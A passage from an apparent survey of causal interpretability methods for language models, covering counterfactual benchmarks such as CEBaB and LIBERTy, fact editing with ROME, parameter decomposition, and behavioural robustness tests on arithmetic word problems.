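Changes in opposite directions cannot cancel, so random changes always raise the result. This also affects the ground truth, because the counterfactual for race replaces the person's name with a random one from another list, and a classifier might react slightly to any new name. Replacing the name with another from the same list would show how much of the 0.014 is due to race.

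### Deleting gender is not switching it

For gender and race, the estimate and the ground truth measure the effects of different interventions. For gender, the ground truth compares a sentence about a woman with the same sentence about a man, while CausaLM compares the original sentence with a representation without gender. Feder and colleagues list this as a limitation, but they take the similarity between the estimate and the ground truth as a sign that the method still works.

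With equal numbers of women and men, a perfect deletion should produce an estimate half the size of the ground truth, not one similar to it. Suppose the classifier gives "joy" a probability of 0.6 for the woman and 0.4 for the man, a difference of 0.2. A prediction made without knowing the gender should lie somewhere in between. If it is 0.55, it differs by 0.05 from the prediction for the woman and by 0.15 from the one for the man, an average of 0.10. The average is the same wherever the prediction lies between the two. In the six comparisons for gender and race, CausaLM's estimates were between about two and seven times the expected half.

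Part of the excess may come from the new classifier. Without access to gender, the classifier can learn to rely more on the emotion words, so its predictions need not lie between the original model's predictions for a woman and for a man. TReATE would then measure how the original model differs from one that never had access to gender. This difference is worth measuring, but it is not the same as how much the original model uses gender.

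Adjectives avoid this problem because the ground truth also removes them, but it does so differently. The ground truth deletes "terrible", which takes away a strong sign of a negative review. CausaLM leaves "terrible" in the text and trains BERT not to predict where adjectives occur, which need not affect how BERT represents the word's meaning. It is unclear why both methods should move the predictions by nearly 0.4.

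### What ordinary retraining would have done

Another explanation is that any retraining changes predictions. Feder and colleagues anticipated this and trained a third BERT on the same texts with the hidden-word task alone. They defined the effect of this ordinary retraining as the distance between the original model's predictions and the third model's. If that distance were close to zero, CausaLM's effects would have to come from the forgetting and the control task. The paper doesn't report its value.

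A footnote reports that CausaLM's estimates were very similar when the researchers started from the ordinarily retrained BERT instead of the original. This could happen if the two starting points made nearly the same predictions. It could also happen if each round of training shifted the predictions by a similar amount in an unrelated direction, just as each corner of an equilateral triangle is equally far from the other two. Only the missing value could distinguish these cases.

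The paper compares the three encoders on accuracy. The researchers trained classifiers on the aggressive data, where the concept helps predict the label, and tested them on the balanced data, where it does not.

| Treated concept | Original BERT | Ordinary retraining | CausaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 75.0% | 74.4% | 79.3% |
| Topic | 58.4% | 56.4% | 74.2% |
| Gender | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.1% |
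| Race | 92.2% | 91.9% | 97.0% |

CausaLM made the classifiers rely less on the misleading correlation, while ordinary retraining did not. This is good evidence that the forgetting has a specific effect, and it makes CausaLM useful for reducing bias. But two models with the same accuracy can still assign different probabilities to individual texts, so the table does not show how much of each estimate is due to retraining in general.

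For race, the entire difference between the two models was 0.046 in the balanced version, so general disturbance can hardly have been much larger. This rough limit applies to short sentences from templates. The paper offers no comparable limit for long reviews, where the estimates are around 0.4.

### Restaurant reviews with human-written counterfactuals

Templates are easy to edit but unlike ordinary writing, and automatic deletion can leave odd sentences. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, therefore paid people to write the counterfactuals. Starting from 2,299 restaurant reviews on the booking site OpenTable, workers changed what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and left the rest alone. In one simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" is edited to call the lobster terrible, and the rating falls from four stars to two.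 The dataset has 15,089 texts, each labeled by five people. For 99 percent of the edits, a majority of the five agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

The reviews can be used to compare a model's responses with those of human readers. Changing the food from bad to good raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT classifier's rating by 1.90. The same change in service raised them by 0.98 and 1.42, so service affected the classifier's rating too strongly compared with the human rating.

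CEBaB is mainly meant to test explanation methods. The true effect for one review is the change in the model's output when the edited version replaces the original. The explanation method predicts this change without access to the edited version, and its error is the distance between the predicted and the true change. Abraham and colleagues measured this distance in three ways. One compares only the direction of the change across the five star ratings, another compares only its size, and the third combines both. The table shows the errors for BERT, and lower values are better.

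| Method | Combined error | Direction error | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Another review with the desired labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Nullspace projection | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The second row is a baseline. To estimate what would happen if the food were bad, it finds a real review with bad food and otherwise the same labels, and uses the model's output for that review. S-Learner fits a simple formula that predicts the model's output from the labels of the four aspects, then changes one label in the formula. Both did better than CausaLM on every measure. CausaLM estimated the size of an effect no better than a random guess would, and nullspace projection, which had done badly on gender and race, did better than CausaLM on two of the three measures.

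Several features of the test put CausaLM at a disadvantage. CausaLM can estimate only the effect of removing a concept, but in about two fifths of CEBaB's pairs, one review praises the aspect and the other criticises it. CausaLM predicts the same change whether an edit turns praise of the food into criticism or removes any mention of it. The test also scores estimates for individual reviews, whereas the 2021 experiments compared averages. Abraham and colleagues also set λ to 0.1, a tenth of the original weight, so BERT may have forgotten less of the concept.

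Nullspace projection also has the first two of these handicaps, so they do not explain why it did better than CausaLM. Abraham and colleagues point out that nullspace projection and the simple baseline both use the original model directly, while CausaLM trains a new one. This fits the doubts about retraining. But the pattern did not hold when the classifier was GPT-2. There, nullspace projection predicted the direction of effects no better than chance, and CausaLM did somewhat better, with an error of 0.82.

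### Causal Proxy Models

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) used CEBaB's edited reviews for training, which the methods in that comparison had not done. A proxy model starts as a copy of the classifier. It is trained to match the classifier's output on an ordinary review, and to predict the classifier's output on the edited version from the original alone.

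The proxy needs to know which change to imagine. In the simpler design, the researchers add a special token to the review that stands for an instruction such as "food becomes negative". The other design uses an intervention on the representation:

1. Choose any other review that criticises the food, run the proxy on it, and store 192 of the 768 numbers from one vector in layer 10.
2. Run the proxy on the original review, but insert the stored numbers in the same place.
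3. Adjust the proxy's weights until its output matches the classifier's output for the human-edited review.

The 192 inserted numbers are the only sign that the food should be bad, so to succeed, the proxy has to learn to keep its information about food there. Unlike CausaLM, which trains a model to forget a concept, this design trains it to store the concept in a known place where researchers can set it to any value.

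| Explaining BERT | Combined error | Direction error | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result on each measure | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Proxy with special token, trained on matched reviews | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Proxy with special token, trained on human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The matched reviews in the middle row are real reviews with the desired labels. This version needs no edited texts, so its improvement from 0.74 to 0.63 is the fairer measure of the method. Human edits help much more, but the test also consists of human edits, so the proxy may partly be learning how CEBaB's workers edit. More data alone was not enough to produce this larger improvement, since S-Learner's combined error fell only from 0.74 to 0.73 when Wu and colleagues gave it the human edits too.

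A proxy predicts how the classifier would behave, so intervening on the proxy does not show where the classifier itself stores a concept. Wu and colleagues suggest using the proxy in place of the classifier, since it rates reviews about as accurately. The explanations then describe the proxy's own behaviour and are more accurate. For BERT, the combined error of the version with inserted numbers fell from 0.45 to 0.38.

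### Counterfactuals written by language models

The premise that machines could not write counterfactual texts was out of date by late 2022. Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to edit the reviews, showing it some human edits as examples. This required no training, and the results were close to those of the proxies. For an LSTM classifier, GPT-3's combined error was 0.49, lower than the 0.54 of the proxy with inserted numbers. But when the prompt contained matched reviews instead of human edits, GPT-3's error rose to 0.76.

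Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, included the causal graph in their instructions to a language model for rewriting texts. They told it which concept to change and which confounders to hold fixed, and could also tell it which concepts might change as a result. On CEBaB, these rewrites gave the best explanations. Searching for a similar existing text instead was up to 1,000 times faster and also worked well, especially when the researchers averaged over several matches.

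The same paper proposes order-faithfulness as a minimum standard for explanations. If an explanation ranks the effect of gender above that of experience, the true effect of gender should be larger. Gat and colleagues prove that explanations from approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard, while explanations based only on correlations can fail it. The proof relies on the approximate counterfactuals producing the right predictions on average. Whether a language model's rewrites do so has to be tested by experiment.

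Testing that requires a ground truth, and Gat and colleagues also used GPT-4 to create one for a new dataset of people's stances on topics such as abortion. This is cheap but risks circularity. If one language model writes the counterfactuals and another writes the correct answers, both can make the same mistake, such as changing the tone along with the stance, and the test will count the mistake as a success.

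### Building the ground truth into the data

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, created texts from equations, so they did not have to guess what the counterfactual should be. Their benchmark has three sets of synthetic texts: interviews about violence against nurses, descriptions of symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. Each set has at least eight concepts, compared with four in CEBaB, and the texts average over 300 words.

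For a job applicant, the procedure works like this:

1. Draw random values and use the equations to calculate the applicant's gender, education, work experience and other concepts.
2. Give GPT-4o these values, a persona and a template based on a real statement, and have it write the text. It always chooses the most probable next word, so the same inputs produce the same text.
3. For the counterfactual, change the gender but keep the random values, the persona and the template. Recalculate every concept that depends on gender, then have GPT-4o write the text again.

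Toker and colleagues used the results to test explanations of five models, from a small fine-tuned encoder to GPT-4o. The error in the table is the average of CEBaB's three distances. The order score is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes, so random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order score |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar text, according to a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 |
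| Text with the desired concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactual written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept removal with LEACE (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

This reverses the ranking on CEBaB, where rewriting had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that rewriting did well there because language models are good at imitating human editors. On their own benchmark, explanations score well if they follow the process that generated the texts.

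The two benchmarks also measure different effects. In the equations for job applicants, gender affects the applicant's quality only through factors such as education and experience. The effect measured with these equations therefore covers everything that gender changes in this artificial population, including the applicant's career. A person who edits "he" to "she" leaves the career as it was. An employer who wants to know whether a model treats equally qualified men and women alike needs this kind of edit.

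A language model that rewrites a statement also cannot determine how much the equations would change the applicant's experience. The matching methods have an advantage here because they draw their matches from texts that the same equations produced. The best matching method may have a further advantage when the model it explains resembles its own encoder. Its error was 0.16 when explaining a fine-tuned encoder and 0.48 when explaining GPT-4o.

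Toker and colleagues did not test CausaLM. The most similar method in their comparison is LEACE, which removes a concept from the representation without retraining the encoder. LEACE's order score of 0.46 is no better than chance, although it damaged BERT much less than nullspace projection did when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used it to remove part of speech. So a method that does little damage to the model can still give a poor estimate of what would happen if the text itself were different.

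The benchmark also measures how strongly each model reacts to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which they had not trained on the synthetic data, reacted less than the fine-tuned models, particularly to race, gender and age. They believe developers had deliberately trained the two models to ignore such traits. But in the interviews with nurses, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than any other model, with a score of 0.724 against a true effect of 0.484. In the descriptions of symptoms, it reacted less than any fine-tuned model to headaches and general weakness, which no developer would train it to ignore. A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that only the fine-tuned models had learned the relationships in the synthetic data.

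## Factual recall in GPT models: changing the weights

CausaLM changes a model's weights only to obtain an encoder that represents texts differently, and it doesn't show what any particular weight does. To find that out, a researcher can change a matrix, or part of one, and measure the effect on the output. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this with facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. They first intervened on activations to find where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact, then rewrote the weights there to test whether they had found the right place.

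### Causal tracing

The search for the place, which they call causal tracing, is a form of mediation analysis with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers store all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model loses information about it and will probably answer wrongly.
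3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but set one representation, at one word and one layer, back to its clean value. The rest of the network computes from there.

Let P be the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, P\* in the corrupted run and P\*(**h**) in the run that restores representation **h**. Then

TE = P − P\*

IE(**h**) = P\*(**h**) − P\*

This is the indirect effect from the gender experiments, measured as a difference in probability instead of a ratio. The counterfactual input is less natural, though, because a noisy embedding doesn't correspond to any word, whereas replacing "key" with "keys" gives another English sentence.

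Over 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single representation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring representations at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, which Meng and colleagues had expected because the model makes its prediction there. At the subject's last token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention recovered only 1.6.

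The researchers then restored representations while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a representation still helped in higher layers but no longer helped in the lowest ones. Information from the lowest layers therefore seems to need further processing by the middle feed-forward layers. Holding attention outputs fixed did not have this effect. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the last word.

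### Writing a fact into one matrix

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix, W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory. The vector that enters it is a key **k**, which identifies the subject, and the output W**k** is a value **v**, which contains what the layer recalls about it. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), takes three steps to move the Space Needle to Paris:

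1. Find the key **k**\* by running the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the vectors that enter W at the name's last token.
2. Search for a value **v**\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token, but hardly changes what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that **k**\* produces **v**\*:

Ŵ = W + **Λ**(C⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ

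**Λ** = (**v**\* − W**k**\*) / ((C⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ**k**\*)

The matrix C measures how much keys from Wikipedia text vary in each direction. Dividing by C concentrates the change in directions where keys from ordinary text vary little.

For a small example, let W be [1, 0; 0, 1], where the semicolon separates the rows, so that every key returns itself. The Space Needle's key is (1, 1), and its value should become (1, 3.5). In ordinary text, the square of the first coordinate averages 4 and that of the second averages 1, so C is [4, 0; 0, 1] and C⁻¹**k**\* is (0.25, 1). The difference between the new and old values is (0, 2.5), and dividing it by 0.25 + 1 gives **Λ** = (0, 2). Therefore

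Ŵ = [1, 0; 0, 1] + [0, 0; 0.5, 2] = [1, 0; 0.5, 3]

The key (1, 1) now gives (1, 3.5), as intended, but the outputs for other keys change too. The key (1, 0) now gives (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0), and (0, 1) gives (0, 3) instead of (0, 1). The error is larger for the coordinate that ordinary text uses less. The change to the weight matrix has rank one because each of its rows is a multiple of the same vector, (0.25, 1).

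### Success, generalisation and specificity

To test the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. It generalises if the same holds for rephrased prompts. It is specific if the old answer stays more probable for related subjects, such as other sights in Seattle. The table shows the percentage of cases that passed each test in GPT-2 XL.

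| Method | Success | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Retraining one layer on the new fact | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as working with "a fellow physician". It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

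These percentages show only which answer is more probable. On the edited prompt, the new answer was on average 97.9 percentage points more probable than the old one, but on rephrased prompts the difference fell to 62.7 points. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing the city of the Space Needle does not change the model's answer when the prompt names Seattle and asks for its landmark.

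Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at other layers and words. It worked best at the subject's last token, and its generalisation peaked at layer 18, near the peak in the tracing results. They took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Storing a fact and changing it

The agreement between these two peaks is an agreement between averages. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it also holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, already knew, and edited each one at nine different layers. With p as the probability of the new, false answer, they measured

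rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

If ROME works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. But at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

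A correlation would have been hard to detect, because the average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer except the last. This can't fully explain the result, since Hase and colleagues found the same with other measures of success, other editing methods, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL. The high scores are also evidence against the original interpretation, because ROME could rewrite a fact at almost any layer, even though the tracing effects of many facts peaked outside the layers that researchers usually edit.

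This is possible because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. Suppose layer 17 normally adds 4 to the score of "Seattle" and layer 6 adds 1 (invented numbers). Layer 17 will have the larger tracing effect. But if an edit makes layer 6 add 10 to the score of "Paris", the model will answer "Paris", even if layer 17 still adds 4 to the score of "Seattle". ROME makes this kind of override more likely because it searches for an output that produces the new answer, regardless of what the layer used to contribute.

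Hase and colleagues then tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing results best predicted editing success when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, as tracing does, but even then they explained only about 3 percent more of the variation in that success. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, which is a different question from where a change would alter the answer. They still credit tracing with identifying the subject's last token as a good position to edit.

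### What a successful edit proves

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a model encodes a behaviour. To find the best possible edit at a given location, they adapted a training method used for aligning models. In their example, the best edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

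Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, agree with the criticism of tracing but object to Hase and colleagues' conclusion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help people change its behaviour. They think ROME falls short because it changes only feed-forward weights, while the decision also depends on attention and the other layers.

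Niu and colleagues also applied ROME to grammar. In GPT-2 XL, they changed the verb after "The authors near the taxi drivers" from "are" to "is". The edited model also produced "The authors near the dancers is", but it still produced "The pilots near the dancers are". They infer that ROME changes associations between particular words rather than the model's grammar. But ROME's key represents a single subject, and any effect on "pilots" would count as an error in CounterFact. The example therefore doesn't show whether some weights implement a general rule for grammatical number. A better test would use a key that represents plural subjects in general.

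In BERT, the same researchers found one neuron associated with "this" and "that" and another associated with "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made words like "several" less probable, but also "scattered", which is not grammatically plural and merely tends to occur with plural nouns. Suppressing the neurons they had found reversed the model's choice of determiner in at most 5.2 percent of sentences. (Setting a neuron to zero for every input is equivalent to deleting its outgoing weights, so this experiment is also an intervention on weights.)

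None of these studies has an independent record of where the model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) supplies one for research on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen information from models. Its designers decide which weights will store the information before training the model on it, so they can check a localisation method against a known answer.

The damage an edit does to other knowledge may depend less on the edit's location than on how much the model's representations of the target and the other knowledge overlap. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning methods the same. Models that represented the target knowledge more separately from the rest achieved a better balance between forgetting the target and retaining the rest.

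### The same text from an edited model

CounterFact can detect side effects only on the prompts it contains. Comparing free text would reveal more, but a model chooses its words partly at random, so two texts will differ even without an edit. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, solve this by separating the randomness from the model. They choose the next word as

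next word = the w with the largest s(w) + u(w)

where s(w) is the model's score for the word and u(w) is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution. This selects every word with exactly its softmax probability. If the random numbers stay the same and only the model changes, any difference between the texts must come from the edit.

Suppose "Paris" scores 3 and "Rome" scores 1, and the random numbers added to these scores are 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 3.2 and 1.9, so the model writes "Paris". If an edit swaps the two scores, the totals become 1.2 and 3.9, and the model writes "Rome". For a text that already exists, the method draws random numbers that would have led the original model to write it.

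Ravfogel and colleagues tested MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers. They used it to edit GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome and, separately, the koala's habitat in New Zealand. They then generated 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences. The edited models' texts differed from the originals by an edit distance of 10 to 15 percent, less than with the other interventions they tested, which included training a model to follow instructions.

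The edit was also less complete than one might expect from ROME's scores. The researchers collected 75 texts in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. Of the counterfactual versions, 54.6 percent placed it in Rome and 45.4 percent still placed it in Paris.

Other details changed along with the city. In one text, the Louvre's founding "in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre" became "in 1108 by Pope Hadrian". This change may be a side effect of the edit, but even the original model might be more likely to mention a pope once a text mentions Rome. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. To separate them, one could insert "Rome" into the original model's text, continue generating with the same random numbers and see which differences remain. The same caution applies to the Wikipedia texts, because one different word can change everything after it.

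The counterfactual text also depends on how the sampling procedure uses random numbers to choose words. A program could instead arrange all the words in a fixed order, give each a share of the interval from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, and pick one with a single random number. Each word would be as likely as before, but the same edit could turn the same original text into a different counterfactual. No experiment on the model's outputs can determine which procedure is right. The researchers justify theirs by its simplicity and its long use in the study of human choice.

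### Splitting weights into parts

ROME can change what a matrix does without explaining what it did before. Parameter decomposition tries to explain it by writing the matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

W ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + **u**₃**v**₃ᵀ + …

Each part multiplies **u** by the input's component along **v** and adds the result to the output. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) calls **v** the direction that a part reads and **u** the direction that it writes. The aim is to find parts such that only a few matter for any given input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights are a natural place to look for a model's mechanisms because training encodes them there.

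*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tested the approach on toy models with known mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to all of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, except the matrices that convert words to vectors and back. About 10,000 parts were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token.

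Deciding which parts the model needs is hard because two parts can cancel each other out, in which case removing both has no effect, but removing only one does. The researchers therefore removed the supposedly unnecessary parts fully or partly in many combinations, including some that an algorithm chose to do as much damage as possible.

They applied this test to the prefix "The princess lost", after which the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

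| Parts identified as necessary | Probability of "her" with the other parts removed | With the most damaging combination found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the six parts carry an association with women from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more probable. The six parts alone predict "her" more confidently than the full model does, because they leave out whatever supports other words. Their failure in the last column shows that the prediction also depends on how the model suppresses those alternatives. Selecting only the neurons that favour one answer had a similar effect in the agreement and gender experiments.

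For "The prince lost", the researchers again found six parts that were enough to predict "his". Those parts were less gender-specific, and when the researchers used only them on the princess prompt, the model still predicted "his". The model therefore seems to default to the masculine pronoun unless something in the prefix counteracts it. Removing a single part from the full model also changed its top prediction for the princess from "her" to "his".

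The decomposition is still approximate. With random partial removals, it predicts text only as well as the original model did after 27 percent of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations also finds some that make its outputs very different from the original model's, so even 150 parts may not be a full account.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, using a part that responded to the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed the part's output direction so that the model would write "o" next, as in a surprised face. The edit worked, and understanding the part made its effect predictable, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning did less damage than the manual edit on text near the emoticons but more elsewhere.

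### Agreement in the weights

There is little evidence from weights about subject-verb agreement. The decomposition includes parts of an attention layer that link verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" or "there". These parts help the model recognise phrases like "it is" and "there are", but they often link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The researchers did not test whether these parts affect the verb's number.

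Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) ran the most direct test in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*. They trained a mask that keeps some columns of a layer's weight matrices and switches off the rest. The training rewarded masks that made outputs similar for prefixes whose subjects were both singular or both plural, and different for prefixes whose subjects differed in number. They then removed the weights that the mask had kept, left the others in place, and compared the model's scores for "is" and "are".

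In GPT-2 small, removing the selected weights from the attention block in layer 6 made the model much worse at choosing the verb. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights did no harm. The selected weights also mattered in sentences with two distracting nouns, although the training sentences had only one. Finlayson and colleagues had found no consistent effect of attention heads in this model, but they changed only where the heads attend. The newer result is good evidence that attention does contribute to agreement. However, Lepori and colleagues could not find such a circuit for agreement in GPT-2 medium.

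Removing the weights is essential to this test. *Break It Down* (2023) describes a control experiment that trained masks on networks with random weights. Such a mask can select a subnetwork that performs a task the full network never learned, but removing the subnetwork showed that the network's behaviour did not depend on it.

The weights behind agreement may also change while the behaviour stays the same. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* follows Pythia-1B through training. By step 2,000, the model chose the right verb in both sentences of 99.0 percent of pairs, compared with 94.8 percent at the end. Two attention heads controlled the choice early on, but a different head did later. By the end, that head and 18 neurons carried most of the information about grammatical number. The researchers identified these components by replacing activations, so they did not test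 whether editing the early heads' weights would still affect agreement in the finished model.

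## Arithmetic word problems: behavioural tests as causal effects

Editing a model's weights requires access to them, which companies rarely give for their strongest models. Behavioural tests, such as the minimal-pair tests of agreement, require only sending the model text and seeing its output. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) used behavioural tests to estimate causal effects in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*. They used arithmetic word problems, in which a researcher can change the numbers and calculate the new correct answer.

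### CheckList and contrast sets

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted behavioural testing from software engineering to language models. Its method, CheckList, lists capabilities, such as handling negation or names, and tests each in up to three ways. The table shows how often a sentiment classifier that Google sold in 2019 failed these tests.

| Type of test | Example | Expected output | Failures |
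|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." | positive or neutral | 54.2% |
| Invariance | Replace "San Jose" with "Denver" in a tweet to an airline | no change | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to the tweet | not more positive | 34.6% |

Invariance and directional tests need no labelled data because they compare the model's outputs before and after a small edit to the input. Each edit is an intervention, and the failure rate is the share of texts in which it had an effect it should not have had, or an effect in the wrong direction.

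CheckList found errors that ordinary accuracy scores had not revealed. BERT correctly labelled 91.5 percent of the sentences with a negation in a standard set of film reviews, but failed on 84.8 percent of short sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Ribeiro and colleagues also contrast their results with those of probes. A probe can recognise names from BERT's representations with 96.7 percent accuracy, but a BERT model trained to detect duplicate questions changed its answer in 11.8 percent of cases when the same name was replaced in both questions.

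A model can pass every invariance test by ignoring its input. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts made small edits to items from ten existing test sets, usually changing the correct answer. The edited versions of one item form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on that set only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly.

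In one example, they changed "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency". The "with" phrase modifies "talks" in the original and "demanded" in the edited version. A parser that always attached the phrase to the same word would get half of such sentences right, but its consistency would be zero. The parser they tested scored 95.7 percent on a standard benchmark, but its consistency on these pairs was 17.3 percent. This gap does not simply reflect harder sentences, since people's accuracy fell by at most 6.8 percentage points on the four datasets where the researchers tested them.

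Failures on these tests are stronger evidence than successes. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, because nobody can write every possible edit of an item. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about fairness. The commercial classifiers correctly labelled sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but passing this simple test does not show that they are fair.

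### A causal graph for word problems

Stolfo and colleagues used a causal graph to organise the tests and show how they relate to one another, which a list of failure rates doesn't do. They name the studies by Finlayson and colleagues and by Feder and colleagues as the closest earlier work, because both estimate causal effects to interpret a model's behaviour. Those studies also intervened inside the model, whereas Stolfo and colleagues changed only the text.

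Take the problem "Mark has 12 trees. If he plants 13 more, the number of trees that he will have is". The graph has six variables:

- **T**, the template, is the text with gaps for the numbers.
- **O**, the operations, is what the template tells the reader to calculate, here an addition.
- **S**, the surface text, is everything else about the wording, such as Mark and the trees.
- **N**, the operands, are the numbers 12 and 13.
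- **G**, the correct answer, is 25.
- **R** is the model's prediction.

The template determines both the operations and the surface text. The operations and operands together determine the correct answer, and ideally only the correct answer influences the prediction. Stolfo and colleagues base this ideal on how people plausibly solve such problems, by first working out the operation and then applying it, though they don't claim to know that people do this.

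A model may also respond to the surface text or the operands in ways unrelated to the answer. For example, it might favour 20 because that number often followed 10 in its training data. The graph shows these unwanted influences as arrows leading directly to R.

### Keeping the answer and changing it

Suppose the answer to a word problem about Mark's trees is 25. Changing the problem so that Mark has 10 trees and plants 15 leaves the answer at 25, so the model's prediction should stay the same. If he has 12 and plants 14, the answer becomes 26 and the prediction should change. Stolfo and colleagues call a model robust if its prediction barely changes after the first kind of edit, and sensitive if its prediction changes correctly after the second.

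Let δ measure the difference between the model's probabilities for the original problem, P, and its probabilities after the edit, P′. The direct effect of the operands is the average of δ over new operands that give the same answer. The total effect is the average of δ when the operands can vary freely, so the answer usually changes. A good model has a low direct effect and a high total effect.

The paper uses two versions of δ. The change in prediction is 1 if the most probable answer changes and 0 if it does not. The relative change in confidence uses the correct answers before and after the edit, g and g′:

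δ = ½ [(P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′)]

With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Problem | Probability of 25 | Probability of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 13 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 10 + 15 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 12 + 14 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Replacing 12 + 13 with 12 + 14 changes the prediction from 25 to 26, so the change in prediction is 1. The relative change in confidence is ½ [(0.60 − 0.10)/0.10 + (0.50 − 0.05)/0.05] = ½ (5 + 9) = 7. Replacing 12 + 13 with 10 + 15 leaves the prediction at 25, so the change in prediction is 0. The relative change in confidence is ½ [(0.60 − 0.40)/0.40 + (0.40 − 0.60)/0.60] = ½ (0.50 − 0.33), or about 0.08.

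Each measure has a weakness. The change in prediction does not depend on whether either answer is right, so a model whose answers were always one too high would have ideal direct and total effects.

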